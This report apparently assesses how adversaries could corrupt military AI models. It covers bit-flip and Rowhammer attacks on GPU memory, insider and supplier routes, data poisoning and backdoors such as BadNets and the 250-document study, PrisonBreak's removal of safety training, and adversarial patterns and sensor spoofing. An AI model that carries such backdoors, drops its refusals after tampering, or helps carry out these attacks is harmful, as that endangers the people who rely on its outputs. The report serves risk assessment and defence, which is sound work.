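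The other defence, DeepDyve, runs a smaller checker model beside the main one and repeats the main model's calculation whenever the two disagree. The researchers flipped 20 bits in each model, assuming that an attacker who can reach one can reach both. DeepDyve then flagged more than 96% of inputs, compared with 9% in normal operation. Repeating the calculation did not correct the errors, because the main model was still using the corrupted parameters. However, the rise in flagged inputs could have alerted an operator to load a clean copy of the model.

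CoarseHammer weakens the argument that keeping parameters secret protects a fielded model. An army that builds on a published model has probably revealed most of the architecture already, even if it later trains the model on classified data. But the experiments covered only ten models, all public, and the largest had 3.8 billion parameters. The results would not apply directly to hardware that keeps the sensitive numbers on the processor chip, where Rowhammer cannot alter them.

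### Language models

Flipping a few bits can also disable a language model. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) summarises an attack called GenBFA, in which three bit flips cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 67.3% to zero. *SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy after a single flip in several language models. The critical bits were spread across many layers and types of parameter, so guarding one layer would not be enough.

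Accidental faults can have the same effect, though rarely. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which researchers randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a small 8-bit language model. Most trials had little effect, but 26 (5.2%) made the model drastically worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers replayed the faults from representative failures one by one, they found single flips that could reproduce the collapse. A unit therefore can't assume sabotage when its language model suddenly fails.

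Many products use a published language model as a component and can inherit its weaknesses. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) tested this in models that combine text with images. The researchers found damaging bits in a language model, then flipped the same positions in image-and-text models built on it, without a new search. Accuracy fell by at least half in every configuration they tested. An adversary could therefore prepare an attack on a public model without ever seeing the military product derived from it, but would still need a way to flip bits in that product.

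GenBFA can break a language model with three bit flips, but according to *SilentStriker* (2025), the attack is easy to detect because it destroys the text's fluency along with its accuracy. The paper's own attack, also called SilentStriker, needs more flips, around 50, but it greatly reduces the accuracy of a model's answers while keeping the text fluent. An analyst who receives a well-written but wrong summary of intercepted messages has less reason to be suspicious than one who receives gibberish.

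### Answers that do not end

Some flips affect the length of an answer more than its content. To finish an answer, a language model has to produce a special end marker. Many recent language models use a design called mixture of experts, in which parts of the model are divided into sub-networks, or experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

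Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found that a small set of experts was far more active when the end marker was due than at other times. They flipped three bits in the router for each of these experts, so that the router selected them less often. The model then tended to keep writing, usually in coherent but repetitive loops, and often reached the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens.

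The table shows their results when the model sorts news stories by subject and the attack picks experts from all layers. The number of flips is calculated at three per expert.

| Model | Flips | Increase in answer length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 111 | 2,510% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 48 | 131% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 120 | 46,400% | 81.0% | 16.0% |
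| GPT-OSS-20B | 75 | 556% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

The percentages are so large partly because a normal answer to this task is only a few tokens long. Lin and colleagues also report an average increase of 5,912%, but they got that figure by switching experts off in software, without flipping any bits. They say the attack largely preserves the quality of the answers. This is fair for Mixtral and GPT-OSS-20B, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answer quality collapsed, and on some tasks it stopped producing meaningful language. A milder version of the attack tripled the length of Mixtral's answers with only six bit flips and left accuracy intact.

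The experiments assume an attacker who knows all the parameters, as anyone can with a published model, and the team did not carry out the flips on real hardware. In a headquarters, the likely harm is delay, because a briefing that never ends ties up computers that other users need. Users would notice that the briefing had not finished.

### Why collapse is easy to cause and easy to see

An attacker who only wants to break a model has a very wide choice of targets. In 32-bit models, nearly half of the parameters are suitable, and in 8-bit models, Yao and colleagues found many different combinations of bits that cause collapse. The attacker also doesn't need the model to give any particular wrong answers. This helps explain why CoarseHammer can work without knowledge of any of the model's parameters.

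The same lack of precision makes the attack easy to detect. A collapsed model is wrong on ordinary inputs as well as on the ones the enemy cares about, so a few examples with known answers will usually expose it. Suppose a classifier is normally right 95% of the time on ten equally common classes, and a technician runs ten test images through it every morning. A sound model will almost never get fewer than five right, while a collapsed model whose answers are random would get five or more right on fewer than two mornings in a thousand.

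The images have to include ones with different correct answers. One of the models that Abumandour and colleagues attacked detects whether an image contains a person. A collapsed version that always outputs "no person" would be right on half of a balanced set of images.

Collapse is therefore most useful to an enemy who needs the model to fail only briefly. A failure that starts an hour before an attack and ends when someone restarts the machine may have served its purpose before the next test. An enemy who wants months of undetected influence needs a model that still works.

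### Edits that change only chosen answers

An attacker can change a few chosen answers and preserve the rest, but fewer bits allow this than allow general damage. Hong and colleagues looked for single bit flips that would make a model misread one particular image while reducing its overall accuracy by less than 5%. In a 32-bit classifier with 2.5 million parameters, about 8,000 parameters (roughly 0.3%) had a bit whose flip could do this for the easiest pair of classes they report, compared with about 47% that had a bit whose flip could cause general damage.

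Such a flip would be of limited use in the field, because the attacker had the exact image and knew the model's parameters. An enemy who wants to hide a launcher needs the model to miss it in photographs not yet taken. A backdoor avoids this difficulty, because the enemy can place the trigger on the launcher itself. *TFL* (2026) traces how research moved from causing general collapse towards attacks of this kind, which cause chosen errors on selected inputs. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Li, Meng and colleagues subtitled "One bit flip is sufficient for backdooring DNNs" (deep neural networks). If that holds widely, a hidden fault may need no more flips than a collapse, though it probably takes much more preparation.

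For language models, the clearest example is PrisonBreak, an attack that both *TFL* and *SilentStriker* describe. Fewer than 25 bit flips disabled the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The model's performance on other tasks stayed largely intact, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the change.

Average accuracy can hide a selective fault even when the fault is severe. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on every class and 2% of the test images show rocket launchers, an edit that makes it miss every launcher and changes nothing else lowers its accuracy only to 93.1%. A technician could easily attribute that drop to a harder batch of images. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* similarly concludes from its measurements that the drop in accuracy does not fully describe a bit flip's effects. Reporting accuracy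 separately for launchers would reveal this fault, though it could still miss a backdoor.

The number of flips matters most for attacks on memory, where each additional flip is harder to achieve. An adversary who can rewrite the model file doesn't face this limit and could train the model further on their own examples, changing millions of parameters slightly while checking that its ordinary answers stay the same. The research on bit flips offers little evidence of how well that would work, but it shows that the number of altered parameters is a poor guide to the harm.

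## Whether an adversary can reach the parameters of a fielded system

An adversary can ruin a model by changing a few bits, but only with access to its stored parameters. That access could come through a supplier, an update, an insider, the hardware that manages a server, or a hostile program on the same machine.

### Suppliers and updates

Much of the published work on access to parameters concerns theft. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies, and listed 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to a company's weights, most of which have real precedents. An attacker might get in through equipment the company buys, plant a flaw in code it builds on, or find a less well-guarded copy of the weights. RAND did not cover unauthorised changes to a model, but a saboteur would get into the company in much the same way as a thief.

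Once inside, a thief has to carry off a file that may fill terabytes, and RAND counts this as a help to the defender because it makes copying easier to notice. A saboteur may need to alter only a few bytes, so a monitor that looks for large transfers would miss the attack. However, the saboteur needs permission to write to the file, and far fewer people and programs have that than have the read permission a thief needs, which every machine that runs the model has.

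RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies against theft no longer has any value. But an army that uses a public model still has to protect its own copy from changes.

Updates are useful to a saboteur because the parameters are supposed to change. If each of the 18th Airborne Corps's 90-day development cycles for Maven delivers a new model, an attacker inside the company that supplies it has about four chances a year to send altered parameters through the approved route. A digital signature would confirm that the file came from that company, but a company unaware of the intrusion would sign the altered file too.

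RAND's experts also scored how feasible each attack is for different kinds of attacker. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only the most common defences, so the scores do not apply to a classified network. The scores may better fit a small firm that labels images or adapts models for a military customer.

### Insiders

RAND's interviewees disagreed about many routes of attack, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An adversary can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired.

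The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* recounts the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors accused of taking more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure. According to the indictment, he uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. Another employee scanned Ding's badge so that he seemed to be at the office during long trips to China. Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after the first. Ding pleaded not guilty.

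The files described chips and software, and nobody has accused Ding of altering a model. The case is relevant because the alleged theft relied on access that came with his job. An engineer who prepares model updates for a military system would have similar access, and would probably also know which test images the customer uses. Knowing the images would make it much easier to build an altered model that passes the tests. Security clearances and a rule that two people must approve each update would make tampering harder, though the badge story suggests that colleagues sometimes help an insider get around controls.

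### Server management hardware

A data-centre server contains small auxiliary computers as well as its main processors. These include the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators manage the server remotely, and the data processing unit, a chip that helps run the data centre. Some of these devices can read and write the server's memory without going through the main processors, an ability called direct memory access.

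Eclypsium, the security firm mentioned earlier for its work on an Nvidia platform, used this kind of access in a demonstration that CNN reported in October 2026. According to the report, carried by Scripps News, the researchers changed a model's weights and vastly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the altered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The report does not give the probability before and after the change or describe the model's performance on other questions, so it is unclear whether the change was as selective as a saboteur would want.

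Direct memory access gives an attacker more control than bit flipping does. The attacker can write any value to any memory address the device can reach. Memory error correction does not detect the change, because the hardware calculates new check bits to match, as it does for any legitimate write.

The attack works only when certain security settings are off, and the attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach one of the auxiliary computers. That access may be easier to get than it sounds. In the summer of 2026, security researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in baseboard management controllers, and CNN reported that the flaws offer a way into the systems Eclypsium studied.

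Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN judged them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. Eclypsium accepts that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

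Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) warns that an adversary who controls a server's hardware or firmware (the software built into it) makes higher-level controls useless, and the firm sells a product that looks for such compromises. Elsewhere, it describes a gap in the security of AI data centres that it says it can fill. This is a reason to be careful about the firm's view of how common the danger is, but a weaker reason to doubt the demonstration, since neither Nvidia nor the outside experts disputed that it works.

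This fits the continuity view quite well. The method is old and defences against it are available, so the danger depends on whether a given server's operators have switched them on.

### Rowhammer and error correction

Rowhammer lets a program change memory it has no permission to access. A memory chip holds each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Each time a program opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. If the program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

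*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that flipping a bit by repeatedly opening a neighbouring row of memory took about 139,000 openings on an older type of memory, but only about 4,800 on one type of low-power memory common in phones and other small devices. Manufacturers have added a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around it by opening other rows as decoys.

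Because the attacker cannot choose which memory cells are weak, a hostile program first has to search its own share of the memory for them, then get the victim's data placed in the same location.

Error-correcting code (ECC) is the usual protection. The hardware stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to repair or report flipped bits. A simple version stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. When the hardware reads a group of four, it assumes the fewest possible bits have flipped. The table shows what happens to a stored 0.

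| Bits flipped | What the hardware reads | What the hardware does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Changes it back to 0000 | Correct |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close | The data is lost, but somebody knows |
| 3 | 0111 | "Repairs" it to 1111 | Wrong, with no alarm |

Real codes use far fewer check bits, but they have the same weakness. A code that can correct one flip and detect two needs valid patterns that differ in at least four places. Three flips can therefore leave the data one flip away from the wrong valid pattern. The hardware then flips that fourth bit, which changes the data to the wrong pattern, and records a routine correction.

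### GPUHammer and the advice to switch on ECC

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. Until 2025, nobody had shown that Rowhammer works on the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, from the University of Toronto, tried it on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card also available in the cloud. They attacked four banks, which are blocks of memory rows, and flipped eight bits.

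Some of the eight bit flips could hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit parameter. A single flip of this kind cut the accuracy of five well-known image models by 56% to 80%, in the worst case from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker needed no special privileges, but had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with both sets of data in the same memory bank. This can happen when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one GPU.

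The experiment also required ECC to be off. That is the default on cards with this type of memory (GDDR6), because ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. In July 2025, Nvidia advised customers to switch it on, which was good advice at the time because ECC could repair the isolated flips that GPUHammer caused.

### From bit flips to control of the computer

Three attacks published in 2026 took over the machine by flipping bits. A GPU keeps tables that record which parts of memory each program may use. A hostile program that can flip the right bit in one of these tables can gain access to the table, rewrite it, and then reach other programs' memory.

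Hu, Brown and colleagues showed in *GDDRHammer* that an ordinary GPU program could in this way read and write all of the host computer's main memory, without physical access to the machine. They also tested 25 cards and found that nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable, so the Toronto team's result was not due to one unusual card. Their method produced an average of 129 bit flips per bank, compared with two in *GPUHammer*.

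Hu and colleagues' attack and a similar one called GeForge worked only when the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched off. A third attack, GPUBreach, took control even with the IOMMU on. ECC stopped all three attacks.

Control of the computer is much more useful to an attacker than a few bit flips. The attacker can write whatever parameter values are needed, without having to hope that a weak memory cell holds an important parameter.

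### GPUThor

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to open the target rows much more often without triggering the memory's built-in defence. On the A6000, the method produced about 2,600 times as many flips as GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16-byte block, the unit that one set of ECC check bits protects.

The team attacked four banks on each of four cards. They first counted bit flips with ECC turned off, which shows how often an attack would exceed what ECC can repair.

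| Card | Flips, ECC off | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips | Result with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 | 94 uncorrectable errors, 1 silent error |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 | Not tested |
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 | Not tested |

Lin and colleagues found 387 double-bit and two triple-bit errors in total. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that, on all four cards, the attack takes over a computer with ECC enabled. Lin and colleagues showed this only on the A6000, because the cloud company that hosted the other three cards did not let them switch ECC on. Some customers therefore cannot follow Nvidia's advice to enable ECC.

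The silent error on the A6000 occurred as ECC theory predicts. Three bits flipped, the hardware treated them as a single-bit error, and its correction flipped a fourth bit. The program kept running, and the team used the error to take full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU on.

An attacker can also use double-bit errors. ECC detects them, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down running programs, and in that time a program can still use the corrupted data. The team needed less than one millisecond to gain control of the host, though only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. Preparation took about four days and the attack less than two minutes. In these experiments, the attacker had the machine to itself, so the timings may not hold on a busy shared server.

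When ECC is on, flipping bits directly in the parameters is still a poor way to cause a silent failure. The team found one silent error in the four banks, which hold about half a gigabyte of the A6000's 48. A search of the whole card might find many more, but extrapolating from one case is risky. The error would also have to land on a parameter that matters. Even CoarseHammer, which works without knowledge of the parameters, needs to hit particular small groups of numbers. An attacker would more plausibly take over the computer first and then rewrite the model.

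A careless attempt would also cause errors that an operator would notice. On the A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped everything on the card until somebody reset it. After the ninth such error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as defective. The operator might still return it to the manufacturer without suspecting an attack. An attacker can avoid most of these errors by finding the weak bits one at a time, which is what the four days of preparation were for.

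Nvidia issued a new notice in August 2026 and, according to The Next Web, now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers add that customers who don't trust each other should not share a card, and that a sudden rise in corrected errors may indicate an attack. However, error counts can miss an attack. Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops rising after a few thousand corrections, and that it records a silent triple-bit error as an ordinary correction.

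### What is unknown about data-centre memory

All four vulnerable cards are workstation models from Nvidia's Ampere generation. The most powerful AI servers use a different type of memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips.

Lin and colleagues caused no bit flips on the A30, the only HBM card they tested. They also caused none on two other Ampere models, several newer workstation and server cards, or an RTX 4090. They searched one gigabyte of memory on each card. According to The Next Web, Nvidia says the same attack patterns produced no flips on cards with HBM2e, a later version of HBM.

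These results are reassuring, but they do not show that HBM is safe. Researchers with special test equipment have made bits flip in HBM2 chips by opening a row about 20,000 times, not far above the 12,300 to 15,800 openings that Lin and colleagues measured on the vulnerable workstation cards. The A30 may therefore have resisted attack because of its built-in defence, which a better attack pattern might get past. On the A6000, improved attack methods raised the number of flips from eight in 2025 to more than 57,000 a year later.

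Lin and colleagues argue that the A100, a widely used server card with HBM, would also let triple-bit errors through, because its ECC is of the same general type. They are probably right about the ECC, but nobody has publicly shown Rowhammer causing such an error on an A100. The newest memory, such as HBM3, has additional error correction inside the chip. Researchers have defeated a similar arrangement in ordinary computer memory, but nobody has published a result either way for GPUs with this memory.

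A headquarters that uses models in a large data centre is therefore probably at less risk from Rowhammer than one that uses workstations. The difference is partly luck, since neither is likely to have chosen its memory with Rowhammer in mind.

### From the laboratory to a war

Rowhammer attacks on GPUs need a hostile program on the same machine. In a commercial cloud, the attacker can rent time on a shared card. An adversary can't do that on a classified network, so the program would have to come in with something that staff install. The Next Web mentions downloaded models and software packages fetched by a training script as examples of untrusted code that runs on GPUs.

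An enemy who can get code onto a classified network often has better uses for it than hammering memory. But code that arrives in a software package may have very limited permissions and be unable to do anything else of value. GPUBreach and GPUThor matter here because they turn a restricted program into one that controls the machine. The attack would still work only if the network used a vulnerable card.

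Isolation from the internet helps but does not fully protect a system. RAND lists digital access to isolated networks among its 38 routes, and it cites the Iranian nuclear programme and several US intelligence agencies as organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. It adds that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. An enemy can therefore do the slow work of gaining access in peacetime, when there is less pressure and more contact with foreign suppliers, and wait until a war begins to alter the parameters.

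Equipment at the front is easier to reach because an enemy can capture it. Tampering with a captured drone's parameters is of little use, since its owners will not get it back. But if the enemy can extract the parameters, it can study them to look for weaknesses in every other drone that runs the same model. Zhang and colleagues counted ignorance of the parameters among the main obstacles to fooling a model from outside, and capture could remove that obstacle. Encrypting the stored model would make extraction harder.

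Equipment that leaves its owners' control and then returns is a more direct danger. A vehicle computer may spend weeks in transit, in a repair workshop or with a partner force. Someone with physical access during that time could replace the model file without attacking a network.

Suppliers are the hardest to keep separate, because armed forces buy many of the same chips, servers and software as everyone else. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study in which Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, found that many critical data-centre components come mostly or exclusively from China. The examples it gives are generators and transformers. Sabotaging these would cut off the power rather than alter a model. The same dependence would be more worrying for management controllers or their firmware, where a hidden flaw could give an attacker the route that Eclypsium demonstrated.

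### Which attackers could use which route

RAND sorts attackers into five levels of capability. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, summarises them in *Securing AI Model Weights* as ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. The third level is broad and includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. RAND judged that eight of its 38 attack routes were probably out of reach for the lowest three levels but feasible for at least one of the top two. RAND's 2026 follow-up on protecting research ideas, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, uses the same five levels.

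No comparable study scores attackers on tampering with military models. The conditions of each route suggest a rough answer.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier or update | Write access to a model at one of the companies involved | State intelligence services; skilled criminals if the supplier is weak |
| Insider | A person who can change a model or approve an update | A disgruntled employee; a state that recruits or places someone |
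| Management hardware | A position on the right network, and protections left off | States; other skilled intruders if the controllers have unrepaired flaws |
| Program on a shared commercial machine | An account, a vulnerable card and specialist knowledge | A strong research team or anyone with similar skills |
| Program on a classified machine | The same, plus a way to get the code in | Probably only well-resourced states |
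| Equipment out of its owners' control | Physical access, and the means to get past any encryption | A state, or a less capable group if the device has little protection |

Eclypsium names China, Russia and the United States as countries that could carry out the attack it describes. Criminals may have the skill to break into a supplier, but they have little reason to secretly alter a military model when they could demand a ransom or sell the access to a state.

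States are also the attackers outsiders know least about. RAND's experts largely agreed on what attackers at the three lower capability levels could do, but disagreed much more about the top two. Many of those with a national security background said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND warns against judging a state's options by what an attack would cost to develop from scratch, because a state can reuse the same tools and access many times.

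One of these routes may soon require less skill. Lin and colleagues plan to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. An attacker who already has a program running on an A6000 will then have much less to work out, but the code will not help anyone get into a classified network.

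## Corruption from outside, through training data and live inputs

An adversary can sometimes interfere with a model without breaking into a network, because much of the model's training data and live input comes from the outside world. The adversary can publish text that a developer later collects, or paint a launcher that a satellite will photograph. But it has less control than an intruder would, because it can't choose which parameters change and usually can't see what the model does.

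### How poisoned examples change parameters

In a simple model, training adjusts each parameter by an amount that depends on the model's error and on the input that the parameter multiplies. If that input is zero, the parameter does not change.

Suppose a model decides whether an image contains a rocket launcher. It calculates a score, *s* = 8 × *shape* + *w* × *pattern* − 4, and converts it into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). *Shape* is 1 if the image contains something launcher-shaped and 0 otherwise, and *pattern* is 1 if it contains a certain painted pattern and 0 otherwise. The pattern never occurs in untampered training images, so the weight *w* has stayed at zero. An image of a launcher scores 4, which gives a probability of 98.2%, and an image of an empty field scores −4, which gives 1.8%.

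An adversary now adds training images of launchers that carry the pattern, labelled "no launcher". The model outputs 0.982 for the first of these, but the label is 0. With a typical training rule and a step size of 0.5, the software lowers all three parameters (the 8, *w* and the −4) by about 0.49. The correctly labelled images soon raise the 8 and the −4 again, because they include plenty of launchers without the pattern, but they leave *w* unchanged because *pattern* is 0 in every one of them. If they fully restore the other two parameters each time, ten poisoned images are enough to make the model miss a launcher that carries the pattern. More poisoned images lower *w* further, and the table assumes that it has reached −8.

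| Image | Probability of "launcher" before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Launcher | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Launcher with the pattern | 98.2% | 1.8% |

A test on ordinary images would give identical results before and after the poisoning. Adding clean data might not dilute the poison, because images without the pattern have no effect on *w*, however many there are. But in real networks, the same parameters help to recognise many different things, and further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor.

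Cruder poisoning is easier to catch. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, one study found that poisoning 3% of a training set lowered accuracy by 11%. A developer who tests the model on clean examples would probably notice a loss of that size.

### BadNets

Research on backdoors usually starts from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* describes a hypothetical customer who pays an outside company to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on the customer's own test images.

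The first experiment used a model that reads handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. The altered models' error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unaltered model's. When the pixel was present, the models gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

The team then trained a model on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, adding copies of stop-sign images that showed a small sticker on the sign and were labeled "speed limit" in the training data. They tried three stickers.

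| Sticker used in training | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

To test the attack physically, the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph of one sign, but it shows that a trigger added digitally in training can work as a physical object.

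Retraining weakened a backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues took an American model that misread almost every sign with a yellow square and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, slightly more than one built from an American model without the backdoor, but only 61.6% of signs with the square. The paper's headline figure, a 25% drop in accuracy, comes from a version in which they amplified the neurons that respond to the square. That version correctly classified only 45.1% of signs with the square, but its accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%. A contractor who adapts a published vision model to recognise launchers might retrain it similarly and end up with a similar fault.

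The attackers in these experiments controlled the whole training process, so they could add as many poisoned images as they liked and adjust the training settings until the backdoor worked. In the digit experiment, the researchers report success with as little as 10% of the training set poisoned. An outsider who can only post material online could never supply a tenth of a large language model's training text. If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the data, even a tiny one, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

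### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the share of poisoned documents in the training data matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

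The poisoned documents began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when each next word in a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack at any size.

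The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the training data, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team also ran smaller experiments with other behaviours. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In these experiments too, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had received, and barely on their share of the training data.

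They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers adapt a finished model with a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Fine-tuning may matter more to armed forces than the original training, because a military customer is likely to adapt a commercial model with its own examples. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though researchers have done less work on how practical this would be.

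### What 250 documents do not show

ExecutiveGov overstates a study's findings when it says that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says in its own account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Gibberish is also convenient to study because it is easy to measure, and for the same reason an analyst would notice it immediately. An enemy would gain much more from a model that wrote fluent reports but underestimated the strength of one brigade whenever its name came up. The model would have to learn a consistent bias in judgement and express it in plausible prose. Anthropic says earlier work found that backdooring code or bypassing safety training is harder than producing gibberish. The fine-tuning experiments did bypass safety training,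 but the attackers put their examples directly into a small training set.

A backdoor also has to survive the rest of the model's development. After a language model has learned from public text, its developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive this later training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In the English-to-German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They describe earlier findings on whether backdoors persist as inconclusive.

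Getting the documents into the training set may be harder than writing them. Anthropic argues that the number of examples was never the main limit on attackers, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The difficulty is getting a page collected and past the developer's filters. However, Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common training set. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

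Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is true for a developer, but an army that buys a finished commercial model probably never receives the training data and has to rely on the developer's inspection. Filtering the data may also miss some attacks. Souly and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which a language model learned to give the attacker's chosen response to a prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training text.

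### Altered objects and spoofed sensors

An enemy can fool a model through its live inputs without tampering with the model itself. A 2022 RAND study concluded that such attacks, when used to hide things, pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies. Its experiments support that conclusion for cameras at long range, but less clearly in other cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker needs to know about a model. They trained a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time, then calculated slight changes to its test images. An attacker with a complete copy of the model reduced its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who didn't know the parameters, training data or design had to develop the changes on a home-made substitute, and still reduced accuracy to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. The conditions favoured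 the attacker, who could alter every pixel directly and whose substitute probably resembled the real model closely.

The physical test went much worse for the attacker. The team drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They knew everything about the three detection models they were trying to fool. When they digitally added the patterns they had calculated to images, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patterns attached to the real Jeep confused the models only at low altitude, for instance by making them mark it as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly enough for it to work. In the team's example of a realistic mission, the aircraft is at 25,000 feet, some 250 kilometres from the target.

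They add that even a pattern that worked 99% of the time would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, the model would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is frequently enough to track it. But this assumes that the model's errors in successive frames are independent. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. The argument also doesn't apply to a satellite that takes one photograph as it passes over, because there are no later frames in which the model could detect the vehicle.

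For radar, the team simulated metal reflectors one foot wide, which show up as bright spots. The reflectors reduced a detection model's score from 57 to 32 out of 100 when placed on vehicles, but had no effect when scattered at random. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its score on such images to 56. Reflectors also attract attention, because analysts know that a bright spot is probably a man-made object.

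The comparison with cheaper deception is clearest for sound. The team tested a model that identifies speakers, using recordings in Mandarin.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated, inaudible noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by only 10% was the most effective method and one of the simplest. It greatly lowered the model's accuracy, and a human listener could not hear the difference. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the calculated noise was designed to fool transcription software, but an attacker can add static or change the sampling rate without any knowledge of the model.

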